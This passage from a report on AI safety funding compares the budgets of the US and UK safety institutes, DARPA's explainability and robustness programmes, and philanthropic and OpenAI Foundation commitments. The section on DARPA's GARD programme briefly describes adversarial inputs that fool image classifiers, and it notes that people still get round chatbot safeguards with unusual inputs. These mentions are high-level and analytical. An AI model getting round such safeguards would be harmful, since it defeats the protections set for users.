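| 2026 | – | up to $10 million | $5 million |
| 2027 | $27 million | undecided in late November 2026 | – |

The institute therefore had at most $40 million over its first three financial years. The British taskforce and institute had £169 million ($211 million at $1.25 to the pound) over roughly the same period.

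### How much NIST used

Spending is best documented for NIST's AI programme as a whole, which includes CAISI. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* shows that Congress appropriated $51.0 million for the programme in 2025 and that NIST obligated $38.2 million, or 75%. Unfilled jobs may explain part of the gap, since the programme had 81 positions but only enough staff time to fill 67.

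NIST kept the rest. For 2026 it planned to obligate $70.0 million, more than its $56.0 million appropriation, by using money left over from earlier years. Growth between the two years would therefore be 10% measured by appropriations and 83% measured by obligations.

If CAISI obligated 75% of a $10 million appropriation in 2025, as the wider programme did, it obligated $7.5 million. This is a rough guess, because a new centre may hire more slowly than an established laboratory or sign large contracts early. Obligations are closer to a foundation's awards than to its payments, because an agency can obligate the full cost of a multi-year contract up front.

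Someone using the broad definition could argue for including much of NIST's other AI work. Counting the whole AI programme would give $56 million for 2026, instead of $10 million for the centre alone, so anyone compiling a total has to specify which of the two they mean by "NIST's AI safety budget".

### The request for 2027

The administration has asked for $27 million for CAISI in 2027, a $16 million increase over the existing base of $11 million. That base is slightly above the $10 million ceiling for 2026, and NIST's 1.7% inflation adjustment accounts for only a little of the difference.

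*NIST Budget Update* (2026), by Gates and Szakal of NIST, gives $28 million instead, apparently because it assigns to CAISI the full $17.0 million increase requested for NIST's AI programme. According to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), $16.1 million of that increase is for CAISI and $0.9 million is for rising costs across the programme.

About $11 million of the increase would pay for rapid testing of American and foreign models. The other $5 million would pay for research and published evaluations, with the stated aim of promoting AI that protects "free speech and American values". A count of safety funding that excludes evaluation would therefore leave out most of the increase. The narrow definition includes tests of whether models can help with cyberattacks or chemical and biological weapons, but it mostly excludes work on how far China's models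 lag behind American ones, unless the purpose is to find dangerous capabilities.

Research grants are a very small part of the plan. NIST expects to spend $5.1 million of the increase on salaries and benefits, $3.0 million on research contracts and $0.8 million on grants. The rest is for equipment, services and other costs. CAISI would therefore remain mainly a testing body, unlike the British institute, which also funds outside alignment research.

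NIST proposed to judge the increase by the number of reports it publishes on advanced models, with eight planned for 2027 instead of four. In June 2026, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. CAISI could continue testing without publishing, but outsiders would find it much harder to see what the money had paid for.

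Congress is also considering a bill that would establish CAISI in law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, or $120 million in total. CAISI would receive nothing until Congress appropriated the money. Some lawmakers wanted to authorise $100 million but dropped the attempt because a House rule limits how much such a bill can add. That limit is below the $27 million the administration requested.

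Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, thinks CAISI probably needs close to $100 million a year (FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*). IFP estimates $84 million for everything the administration has asked CAISI to do, or $26 million for a minimal version. IFP estimated how many people each task needs and budgeted about $350,000 a year for each person, including overheads. It assumed the same senior salary, $195,200, for everyone, which it acknowledges is too high for administrators and too low for the most senior researchers. In its own plan for 34 new jobs at CAISI, NIST assumes an average salary of about $146,000, so the $84 million may be somewhat high.

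Congress had not funded any of these proposals by late November 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* would provide $1.1 billion for NIST, and the House version would provide $1.3 billion. Those totals don't determine CAISI's budget. Temporary funding runs out on 11 December, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. A tally that already lists $27 million for 2027 includes money that has only been requested.

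### The British share of institute funding

The British institute's budget for 2025–26 was about $86 million, and CAISI's for the 2026 financial year was $15 million. Excluding the United Kingdom therefore reduces the combined total of about $101 million by 85%. Transformer similarly reports that the British institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff.

The gap is even wider relative to the size of each government's budget. IFP estimates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year on an AI evaluation centre to match the share of its budget that the United Kingdom spends on one. CAISI's funding is less than 2% of that amount.

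Canada, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and India also have safety institutes, and the European Union does related work through its AI Office. The $101 million excludes all seven, though some have published budgets. The next table therefore uses invented average budgets to show how large they would have to be to change the result.

| Average yearly budget of the other seven | Total with the UK | Total without the UK | UK share |
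|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | $101 million | $15 million | 85% |
| $5 million | $136 million | $50 million | 63% |
| $10 million | $171 million | $85 million | 50% |
| $20 million | $241 million | $155 million | 36% |

The United Kingdom provides most of the money as long as the other seven average less than about $10 million a year. The dataset in *A Genealogy of AI Safety* allows a rough check. Its government entries total $339 million through mid-2026, including $125 million for the first British £100 million. The remaining $214 million averages about $61 million a year since the start of 2023. Even if all of it had gone to the other seven, they would have averaged less than $9 million each a year. Their actual average in the dataset must be lower, because some of the money is American and the Canadian and Australian budgets include future years.

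This is only moderate evidence, because the dataset may be missing whole institutes. It fits a shift that began in the United Kingdom and spread to other countries on a smaller scale. That conclusion is much firmer for the United States than for the other countries.

A full comparison would also have to separate research grants from the institutes' own work. The budget of Canada's institute, for example, probably includes its C$1 million for the Alignment Project. The AI Office also enforces the EU's AI law, with inspection powers that took effect on 2 August 2026, so counting its whole budget would mix safety testing with ordinary regulation.

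Including CAISI raises the public share for 2025 only slightly, from 20% to 22%, if Open Philanthropy is the only donor counted. If the other seven bodies averaged $10 million each, the share would be 33%. They would have to average about $36 million each for the institutes' combined funding to match Open Philanthropy's commitments that year.

### Staff on loan

A safety institute can use staff paid by another part of government. US agencies sometimes lend staff to one another without reimbursement, so the salaries stay in the lending agency's budget. IFP recommends this as a temporary way to expand CAISI. At IFP's estimate of $350,000 per person, ten such loans would be worth $3.5 million a year, nearly a quarter of CAISI's 2026 funding.

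Adding these salaries to the published total would be correct only if CAISI did not reimburse the other agency, because CAISI's own budget would already include any reimbursement. Agencies can also buy evaluations from CAISI. That money comes from the buyer's budget, so a tally should count it either there or at CAISI, but not both.

The same uncertainty affects the British figures. The institute has recruited from the intelligence agencies (The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026)). Its budget covers the salaries of recruits who changed employer, but perhaps not of those on loan from the agencies.

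The proposed EPIC Act would create a foundation through which companies and philanthropists could also fund NIST's work, including fellowships and partnerships at CAISI.

### Classified testing

Agencies that hold the secret information needed for some tests may run those tests themselves. A 2026 executive order assigned several US agencies to decide which models are powerful enough to need special treatment. It also let the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers (Senator Budd's office, 2026). If the NSA pays for such work from its classified budget, outsiders cannot add the amount to CAISI's $15 million.

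Nuclear and homeland security agencies may also pay for tests that need their expertise. The Center for AI Policy welcomed $37 million for the National Nuclear Security Administration in the 2025 budget request, alongside $50 million for the safety institute. A request is not evidence of spending, but the $37 million shows that money for testing AI could be spread across several agencies, and that CAISI's budget may be only part of the American total.

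Staff on loan and classified tests both make public funding look lower than it is. Correcting for them could raise or lower the British share, because the United Kingdom's intelligence agencies may also use their own budgets to test models. Assuming that secret spending is large could support almost any public share, so it would not improve the estimate.

### China

The totals above include nothing for China. Its counterpart to the safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of existing universities, laboratories and government-linked institutes, not a new agency with its own building and staff. Even complete accounts for every member would include much research unrelated to safety, so anyone estimating China's spending would still have to decide which projects to count.

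Leaving China out lowers the estimate of public funding and raises the apparent British share, both by unknown amounts. If Chinese public bodies spent $71 million a year on comparable work, they and CAISI together would spend as much as the British institute. The American and British budgets don't show whether China spends more or less than that. The evidence that the shift is mainly British therefore covers only countries whose institutes publish budgets, and it is strongest for the comparison with the United States.

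## Government programmes for trustworthy AI

Governments funded research on making AI reliable and understandable years before they set up safety institutes. This research, which they often called trustworthy AI, fits the broad definition of AI safety but mostly falls outside the narrow one. Including it can change whether government or philanthropy counts as the larger funder. From 2017 to 2020, two American defence programmes had budgets totalling about $132 million, slightly more than philanthropists gave to AI safety in those years by McAleese's count.

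### Explainable AI and Assured Autonomy

Many machine learning systems give an answer without a reason. DARPA, the US defence research agency, planned its Explainable AI programme in 2015 to help people understand, trust and manage such systems. The research ran from 2017 to 2021, according to *DARPA’s Explainable AI (XAI) program* by Gunning, Vorm and colleagues.

DARPA paid for new kinds of interpretable model and for interfaces that turn a model's workings into explanations. Its *RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2018) lists plans for three early prototypes: a modified neural network, a model built around cause and effect, and a tool that builds an explainable model of an existing opaque system. The agency also wanted a computational model that could predict how well an explanation would work. DARPA justified the work by saying it expected autonomous systems to take on more sensitive military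 missions, and that senior leaders would need explanations before they felt confident enough to deploy them.

The programme's budget was $11.1 million in the 2017 financial year, $17.4 million in 2018 and $18.8 million in 2019, and DARPA requested $26.1 million for 2020, according to its *RDT&E Project Justification* (2019). These four figures total $73.4 million, excluding the programme's final year. Requests are only a rough guide to actual budgets, since DARPA requested $22.0 million for 2019 and received 14% less.

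One of the teams, from the company Charles River Analytics, worked with researchers at two universities and developed a way to find causes and effects among the activations inside an image-recognition network (*Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems*, 2020). In *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, which looks back on the project, Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021) reported that many agents trained by trial and error seemed to perform well but were extremely brittle. They also found that people formed badly wrong ideas of how an AI system worked, and that explanations often failed to correct those ideas.

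All of this fits the broad definition, which includes explainability. It does not fit the narrow one because DARPA's goal was for soldiers to use AI well, not to prevent a catastrophe.

Assured Autonomy, which DARPA described as an outgrowth of Explainable AI, is harder to classify. Its budget was $15.7 million in 2018 and $17.5 million in 2019, with a request for $25.6 million in 2020. The programme dealt with vehicles and other machines that use machine learning to perceive their surroundings or control their movements. Existing safety certification methods worked only for systems that do not learn and that operate in familiar conditions.

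DARPA wanted researchers to prove that a learned controller has certain safety properties, for example that it never steers a vehicle within a set distance of an obstacle. A proof made before deployment may rest on assumptions that later fail, so the programme also funded monitors that detect when conditions differ from those in the training data, and assurance cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) that engineers could re-evaluate while the system was running.

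A project to certify a learned controller for a driverless lorry clearly counts under the broad definition but probably not under the narrow one, because it aims to prevent crashes by present-day machines. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme originally pursued the same kind of mathematical guarantee, yet it fits the narrow definition well. Two projects could use nearly identical mathematics and be classified differently because their funders had different worries. This is awkward, but it follows from defining the field by its aims, and someone who makes an exception for the lorry would have to make many others.

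### GARD

A small change to an input can make a machine learning system give a badly wrong answer. DARPA (2019) gave the example of an altered stop sign that a self-driving car's software read as a 45 mph speed limit. The agency called such attacks an "acute safety challenge" and launched the Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) programme to find better defences.

DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), a call for proposals, offered funding for theory explaining why models are vulnerable, general defences, and a framework to test those defences in realistic scenarios. It excluded research on stopping a single attack, because attackers had usually found a way round such defences. Teams had to consider both attackers who know every detail of a model and attackers who know almost nothing about it. Some teams would work on poisoned training data.

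A team led by the University of Maryland won $3.1 million for work that included defences with mathematical guarantees, according to UMIACS's *DARPA Awards $3.1M for ML Researchers to Counter Rising Threat of Attacks*. A typical guarantee of this kind has the form

f(x + δ) = f(x) for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ r

Here f is the classifier, x is the original input, δ is the attacker's alteration and r is the size of the largest alteration the guarantee covers. The guarantee holds even against attacks nobody has invented yet, provided the alteration is small by the chosen measure. A sticker on a road sign changes a few pixels by a lot, so it can fall outside a guarantee that covers tiny changes to every pixel. DARPA pointed out the same weakness in one of the most promising defences of the time.

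The Maryland researchers wanted to protect systems such as those that detect copyright violations, terrorists and fake news. Their award fits the broad definition. Under the narrow definition it looks like ordinary computer security, although a theory of why models are vulnerable might also help with much more capable systems.

GARD's total cost is harder to establish. The Pentagon requested $10 million for it in the 2024 financial year and nothing for 2025, because the programme was ending (DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024)). *A Genealogy of AI Safety* also gives $10 million for GARD. That figure therefore seems to cover only the programme's final year, and DARPA had planned to run it for four years. If every year cost the same, the total would be $40 million.

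### TRAILS and a Horizon Europe call

The Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society (TRAILS) began in May 2023 with a $20 million award from the NSF and NIST. The University of Maryland, which leads the institute, described plans for computer scientists to work with social scientists, legal scholars and affected communities on what trust in AI means, how to build trustworthy systems and which policies would help (University of Maryland, 2023). NIST emphasised ethics, human rights and people whose voices mainstream AI development has left out.

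TRAILS's first small grants went to eight projects and totalled more than $1.5 million, according to Granted AI, a grants search service. The projects ranged from chatbots that help people stop smoking to robots for autism care. Studying whether such a chatbot treats all its users fairly would fit the broad definition, but building a better chatbot would not, even if an institute for trustworthy AI funded it. Almost none of the work fits the narrow definition.

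TRAILS opened too late to affect any comparison before 2023. Its $20 million award would be worth $4 million a year if spread over five years. Adding NIST's budget to a tally that includes the award could count NIST's part of it twice, if that budget already includes it.

The EU's Horizon Europe research programme asked for proposals on trustworthy AI, due by October 2021. One topic had €36 million of the call's €206 million budget (Ideal-ist, a network that advises applicants). The topic's full title, given in CORDIS's *Verifiable robustness, energy efficiency and transparency for Trustworthy AI*, refers to scientific excellence that boosts "industrial competitiveness". The European Commission wanted AI that was safer, more robust and easier to explain, partly because it thought people would not accept the technology otherwise.

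Research on energy efficiency doesn't fit even the broad definition unless it also makes a system more reliable, so counting all €36 million would probably overstate the total. HaDEA (2026), the agency that manages part of the Horizon programme, describes a more recent project to develop AI that simulates turbulence, weather and ocean currents. The researchers will test it in nuclear energy, particle physics and meteorology. They also want the system to be robust and to report how uncertain its results are. Those features fit the broad definition, but the project seems to be mainly about better simulations.

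| Programme | Kind of project | Broad definition | Narrow definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainable AI | Interpretable models and explanations for users | Yes | Mostly no |
| Assured Autonomy | Proofs and monitors for learned controllers | Yes | Probably no |
| GARD | Theory and general defences | Yes | Mostly no |
| GARD | Tests of defences | Yes | Mostly no |
| TRAILS | Fairness, public participation and policy | Yes | Rarely |
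| TRAILS | Health chatbots and care robots | Partly | No |
| Horizon topic | Robustness, safety and transparency | Yes | Mostly no |
| Horizon topic | Energy efficiency | Mostly no | No |

### Counting programmes, keywords or awards

Nobody publishes an official total for this research. The American think tank SCSP (2024) found that even AI research as a whole is hard to track because US agencies do not report it in a standard way, and temporary budgets make each programme's funding particularly hard to determine. Any total therefore has to be estimated, and the method of estimation can affect the result as much as the definition of the research does.

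The quickest way to estimate government funding for trustworthy AI is to add up the budgets of programmes named for it, but this misses relevant grants from general programmes, which can be the majority. *Trust Issues*, from the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, put the US National Science Foundation's (NSF's) dedicated programmes for trustworthy AI at around $20 million a year, out of nearly $800 million for all AI research. The think tank's analysts also classified individual grants from the NSF's computer science directorate and found that 10–15% of its AI money went to trustworthy AI. If the same proportion held across the NSF, the total would be $80 million to $120 million a year, four to six times the figure for the dedicated programmes.

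Counting whole programmes can also inflate a total. The US president's budget request for 2025 included an additional $310 million for DARPA's AI Forward initiative, which the White House described as research on trustworthy technology. That is nearly twice what Coefficient Giving reported committing to AI safety in 2024. A tally that counted the full amount as safety funding because of that description would put governments ahead of philanthropy on this one item, regardless of what the researchers studied.

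Keyword searches cover every programme but match words regardless of what they mean in context. Quartz searched federal grants for five phrases, including "machine learning" and "neural network", and found nearly $1 billion since 2003. The results included research on bird migration and assessments of astronauts. Adding a word such as "robust" would not fix this, because engineers use it about almost anything. A search for "deception", which in AI safety usually means a model misleading people, could also return GARD because the word is in its full name. That programme was about people's attempts to fool models.

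The choice of database causes other omissions. Schoeberl and Dohmen of CSET studied American AI funding through competitive grants, but DARPA could also fund GARD teams through contracts, which a tally of grants alone could miss. Intel, for example, was the prime contractor in a four-year GARD project with the Georgia Institute of Technology.

Reading awards one by one is the most accurate method, but by far the slowest. The Federation of American Scientists started with a deliberately broad keyword search, which found about 1,000 NSF grants a year from 2018 to 2022. Its analysts read the titles and abstracts of a random 100 from each year. They removed grants that were not about AI and sorted the rest by purpose: interpretability, robustness, fairness, privacy, improving AI's capabilities, or applying AI to other subjects.

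The small samples make the yearly results uncertain. If the true proportion is 12.5%, a random sample of 100 grants has a 95% margin of error of about 6.5 percentage points. Removing the irrelevant grants widens the margin, as does the variation in grant size. Pooling all 500 grants cuts it to about 3 points, so the five-year average is much more reliable than any single year. The analysts also reported that privacy research grew from under 1% of AI funding to over 6%. That could be a real change, but in samples this small it may be the result of just five or six grants.

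Abstracts often list several aims, so classifying projects requires judgement. Projects with at least a partial focus on trustworthy AI received about 18% of the money, while those with it as their main purpose received 10–15%. One UCLA-led project, from the programme that the NSF ran with Open Philanthropy, aimed to reduce unexpected failures, prevent discrimination and align AI with human values (NSF). It could be classified as robustness, fairness or alignment. Applicants also have a reason to emphasise what funders want, so an abstract may exaggerate how much of a project concerns safety.

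In an invented example, an agency makes 100 AI grants of $500,000 each. Twelve of them, worth $6 million in total, fit the broad definition. Philanthropists also give $6 million, so the correct public share is 50%.

| Method | Grants counted | Grants that fit | Total | Public share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole programme | 4 | 3 | $2 million | 25% |
| Keyword search | 20 | 9 | $10 million | 63% |
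| Reading, main aim only | 10 | 10 | $5 million | 45% |
| Reading, any stated aim | 17 | 12 | $8.5 million | 59% |

The dedicated programme in this example includes one irrelevant grant and misses nine relevant ones. The keyword search misses three relevant grants and includes 11 irrelevant ones. Reading the grants is the most accurate method, but the two readers still disagree about which sector is larger.

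### Governments against philanthropy before 2023

The next comparison is between DARPA's Explainable AI and Assured Autonomy programmes and the yearly totals behind McAleese's chart of philanthropic funding. It counts each programme's full budget because DARPA's budget documents give figures for whole programmes. The DARPA figures for 2020 are budget requests.

| Year | The two DARPA programmes | Philanthropic awards |
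|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $11.1 million | $43.2 million |
| 2018 | $33.1 million | $4.3 million |
| 2019 | $36.4 million | $63.8 million |
| 2020 | $51.6 million | $19.6 million |
| **Total** | **$132.2 million** | **$130.9 million** |

The DARPA and philanthropic totals are too close to show which is larger. If DARPA received 14% less than it requested for 2020, as happened to its Explainable AI programme the year before, its total would fall to about $125 million. But the philanthropic total includes all of Open Philanthropy's $55 million grant to CSET. Spreading that grant over its five years would move $33 million beyond 2020 and lower the philanthropic total to about $98 million.

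The NSF's computer science directorate did not spend the whole $800 million, and AI budgets were probably smaller in 2018 than when the Federation of American Scientists was writing. Suppose the directorate spent $300 million a year on AI from 2018 to 2020. If 10–15% of that went to trustworthy AI, the field would have received $90 million to $135 million over the three years. Including this money would raise public funding to between $222 million and $267 million, and the public share for 2017 to 2020 would be 63–67%, before counting any other agency or country.

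However, McAleese's figures use a narrow definition, and a fair comparison would also include foundations' grants for work on biased algorithms and similar problems. Those grants would have had to total between $91 million and $136 million over the four years for philanthropic funding to match that of DARPA and the NSF. Governments therefore probably spent more under the broad definition, but how much more is uncertain because the figures leave out those grants.

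Governments' lead over philanthropy is harder to show for 2021 and 2022, when philanthropic awards totalled $209.5 million. At the same assumed rate, the NSF would have spent $60 million to $90 million on trustworthy AI over the two years. The Horizon topic adds about $40 million at $1.10 to the euro, and GARD adds about $20 million at $10 million a year. The total is $120 million to $150 million, which is $60 million to $90 million short of the philanthropic awards. Governments could plausibly have spent that much more, since these figures leave out the last year of Explainable AI, any later spending on Assured Autonomy, and all spending by national governments in Europe.

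### Whether this research should count

Farquhar's and McAleese's rules would leave out nearly all of these programmes, because their tallies are meant to measure spending motivated by worry about the risks from advanced AI.

The funders' explanations support this approach. DARPA wanted systems that the military could trust, and the European Commission wanted public acceptance and competitive companies. Both would probably have funded most of this research even if nobody had worried about advanced AI. DARPA's motives seem to have changed little. Its newer CLARA programme combines machine learning with automated reasoning because machine learning alone is hard to verify, which has slowed military adoption (Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA researchers ask industry for high-assurance artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning*).

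Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition leads to the opposite conclusion. If a self-driving car misreads a stop sign and hits a pedestrian, an AI system has caused harm, whether or not the car's software counts as advanced. The Federation of American Scientists, which did not address the dispute over tallies, argued that companies may have too little incentive to do this research. Coefficient Giving makes much the same argument for philanthropic funding of AI safety. The Federation also urged the NSF to direct more of the research towards large models such as GPT-4, a recommendation that assumes the methods can work on more capable systems.

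Whether this research carries over to current AI systems varies by programme. The Charles River team's causal analysis of a neural network resembles interpretability research that funding tallies already count when Open Philanthropy pays for it. But researchers in Explainable AI mostly explained individual decisions, according to *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems*. Knowing why a model gave one answer does little to predict how it will behave in a new situation. GARD's central problem is more relevant today, since people still get around chatbots' safeguards by finding unusual inputs, much as attackers fooled the image classifiers of 2019.

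Some of this research could increase risk. An explanation that makes people trust a system more than it deserves may lead them to use it where it will fail. Druce and colleagues found that mistaken beliefs about AI systems are hard to correct. DARPA hoped that Assured Autonomy would let the military deploy learning systems faster. The possibility of increasing risk is a good reason to doubt a particular project's value, but only weakly supports leaving it out of a tally, since reinforcement learning from human feedback counts as safety work despite its commercial benefits.

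The disagreement is about what the public share should measure. Most of these programmes should be excluded if the aim is to show which sector responded to the risks of advanced AI. If the aim is to show who paid for the methods now available to make AI safer, the share should include the parts that contributed to those methods, whatever the funder intended.

Counting only half of the DARPA money in the table lowers the public share for 2017 to 2020 from 50% to 34%, and counting only a tenth lowers it to 9%. The philanthropic column should get the same scrutiny, because the OpenAI and CSET grants make up $85 million of its $130.9 million and paid for a great deal besides safety. Leaving out both grants and counting half of the DARPA money gives a public share of 59%.

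## Philanthropic money since 2023

Philanthropic funding for AI safety fell from $117 million in 2022 to $80 million in 2023 by McAleese's count, mainly because FTX had collapsed. It then grew much faster than the budgets of the British and American safety institutes. Without that growth, governments would have provided more than philanthropies by 2025, when the two institutes alone had about $101 million. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, committed $351 million that year, more than four times McAleese's 2023 total for all the philanthropic funds, although part of the difference comes from Coefficient Giving's wider categories.

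### Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million in 2024 and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. It gives two main reasons for the increase. Its staff now think that AI could transform society within a few years, so they want to fund urgent work sooner. They also expect many new donors to enter the field, and organisations need time to hire and plan before they can use much larger sums well.

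Coefficient Giving simplified its approval process so that it could give away more money. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. For example, the organisation approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medallist, 12 days after first speaking with him. Tsimerman will use the money to start an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety.

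Much of the growth comes from a few very large grants. The largest, to Geoffrey Irving's new alignment research organisation, Resolution, is $160 million, nearly as much as Coefficient Giving committed to the whole field in 2024. Adding the Tsimerman grant and the latest awards to Redwood Research and Epoch AI brings the total to $308 million, about 30% of the $1 billion expected for 2026. Large grants to OpenAI and CSET also dominated the tallies for 2017 to 2019, but there is less doubt about whether to count the newer grants because all four recipients work mainly on AI risk or on tracking AI progress.

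The length of the grants matters more. Coefficient Giving recommended a two-year grant of more than $70 million to Redwood. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan 2026) lists the grant as $36 million, probably the amount for one year. Either figure is reasonable, depending on whether a tally counts commitments or disbursements.

The next table roughly converts Coefficient Giving's commitments into yearly spending. It assumes each year's commitments are spent evenly over three years, starting in the year of the award. For 2022 and 2023, it uses McAleese's figures of $73 million and $46 million.

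| Year | Committed | Spread over three years |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $96 million |
| 2025 | $351 million | $188 million |
| 2026 | about $1 billion | $506 million |

Spreading the grants roughly halves the totals for 2025 and 2026, but Coefficient Giving's total still exceeds that of the British and American institutes in all three years. In 2025 it is $188 million, nearly twice their $101 million. Governments would have matched this one funder that year if other public bodies had spent $87 million on comparable work, which is possible because the $101 million excludes research councils and all other countries. It seems much less likely that governments matched it in 2026, when the British institute's budget fell.

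The risk of double-counting other donors' money is also growing. Coefficient Giving directed over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures across all causes in 2025, more than twice as much as in 2024, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*.

### Smaller philanthropic funders

McAleese's 2024 table lists about $25 million from philanthropic funders other than Open Philanthropy, including $5 million from the Future of Life Institute (FLI). The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $30 million in 2023. If FLI and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave the same amounts in 2025, they would add $35 million to Coefficient Giving's $351 million, an increase of 10%.

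AISI names Schmidt Sciences among the original backers of the Alignment Project. Even if Schmidt Sciences had paid for the entire original fund of £15 million (about $20 million), that would have added less than 6% to Coefficient Giving's commitments for 2025. Other partners also paid, so its actual contribution must have been smaller.

The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000, is in transition, which may delay its payments, according to *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. A training organisation founded in 2022 started making its own grants in 2026. These are among the smallest funders, so the changes hardly affect the public share of funding, but they matter a great deal to independent researchers looking for a salary.

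FLI could have a larger effect because it kept most of the cryptocurrency it received in 2021. If it spent $100 million of that in one year, it would add more to philanthropic funding than the British institute adds to public funding. Until FLI spends the money, it is an asset and should not be counted as a commitment or a disbursement.

### The OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its original nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, which controls the for-profit company and owns a large part of it. The Foundation committed $25 billion to two programmes, one on life sciences and curing diseases and the other on what it calls AI resilience. It describes this as a single commitment, so the AI safety portion could be most of it or very little.

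The timetable is also vague. When the Foundation made its first grants after the restructuring, it had not said how quickly it would spend the money, according to The Hill's *OpenAI awards $40.5M to a wide range of nonprofits*. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, OpenAI co-founder Zaremba later wrote only that the Foundation expected to invest it "in the years ahead".

Zaremba divides AI resilience into four areas:

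- preventing engineered pandemics, for example with better detection, protective equipment and indoor air cleaning
- defending critical computer systems, especially those of organisations that cannot afford good security
- making AI models truthful, reliable and controllable
- studying how AI affects young people.

Work on making models controllable clearly fits the narrow definition. The pandemic work is harder to classify. Zaremba justifies it partly by the risk that AI will help someone design a dangerous pathogen, but air filters work equally well against natural viruses. Coefficient Giving reports its biosecurity grants separately, and those grants had passed $150 million for 2026 when it published its AI figures. A tally that includes the OpenAI Foundation's pandemic grants should include Coefficient Giving's too. Research on young people might fit the broad definition if it looks for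 harm caused by AI products, but most of it would fall outside the narrow one.

Let T be the number of years over which the Foundation spends the $25 billion, a the fraction that goes to AI resilience, and m the fraction of resilience money that goes to model safety. The average yearly amount for model safety is

$25 billion × a × m / T

The values in the next table are invented, but none of them conflicts with the Foundation's announcements.

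| Years | Resilience | Model safety within resilience | Model safety per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | one half | one half | $1.25 billion |
| 10 | one half | one quarter | $313 million |
| 20 | one fifth | one quarter | $63 million |

The highest result would make the Foundation a larger funder of AI safety than Coefficient Giving, while the lowest is below the British institute's budget. The size of the commitment is therefore weak evidence of yearly AI safety funding.

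#### What the Foundation has paid

The Foundation made about $41 million in grants in 2025, according to a New York Times report on its tax filing, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Of that, $40.5 million went to 208 community organisations through the People-First AI Fund, according to the OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. That leaves about half a million dollars for everything else, so the Foundation funded almost no AI safety work in 2025, the year it committed $25 billion.

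The OpenAI Foundation's grants grew quickly in 2026. In March it said it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year in life sciences, jobs, AI resilience and community programmes. According to *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, it approved $1 billion in the eight months to early December and paid out several hundred million dollars of it. At that rate, it would take about 17 years to approve $25 billion. The original commitment would take longer to use up, because it doesn't cover jobs and community programmes, which account for some of the $1 billion.

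Much of the $1 billion is for work unrelated to AI safety. In April, the Foundation announced $100 million for life sciences, beginning with Alzheimer's disease. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets. Another $50 million went to 163 nonprofits that provide local services, arts and journalism (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026). If all of these grants are part of the $1 billion, at most $725 million remains for AI resilience, jobs and other projects.

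Zaremba wrote that the Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants. If the four areas received equal shares, model safety would get about $33 million. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimates that the Foundation will give $250 million to AI safety in 2026, which is plausible as a total for resilience but may be too high under the narrow definition.

In September 2026, OpenAI the company promised $1 billion of its own spending on cyberdefence, separate from the Foundation's commitment. It is offering AI tools, training and technical help to operators of essential services (The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026)). The commitment may cost OpenAI less than $1 billion in cash, because providing access to an AI model usually costs the developer less than the list price.

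The Foundation can afford much larger grants, at least on paper. It started 2025 with about $14 million and ended it with assets of $167 billion, making it the largest charity in the United States. Of this, $140.2 billion was equity in OpenAI and $26.8 billion was rights to more shares, so the Foundation probably has to turn some of it into cash before it can pay very large grants. US private foundations generally have to pay out about 5% of their investment assets each year, which would be more than $8 billion here, but this rule does not apply to the OpenAI Foundation because it is not a private foundation.

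### Giving from Anthropic's shares

By January 2026, Anthropic's seven co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth (IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Co-Founders Pledge to Donate 80% of Wealth as AI Risks Mount* (2026)). When the company listed on the stock market that November, 80% of the founders' equity was worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). Anthropic itself has pledged 5% of its shares, which it plans to put into a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. At the company's listing value of $1.5 trillion, those shares would be worth $75 billion.

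The founders' pledge is for charity in general, and its value depends on the share price. A 10% fall in the price would reduce it by $11.2 billion, about 11 times what Coefficient Giving expected to commit to AI safety in 2026. At least one founder planned to donate to a US government savings programme for children, which would not count as AI safety funding under any definition.

Anthropic's 5,300 employees are another possible source. Many of them cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, so the listing can have led to few staff gifts in 2026. Some may also choose to wait for the shares to rise. Buyers had reportedly struggled to find employees willing to sell, and many staff seemed to think Anthropic would become more valuable (Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*). But employees who expect powerful AI within a few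 years have a reason to give sooner.

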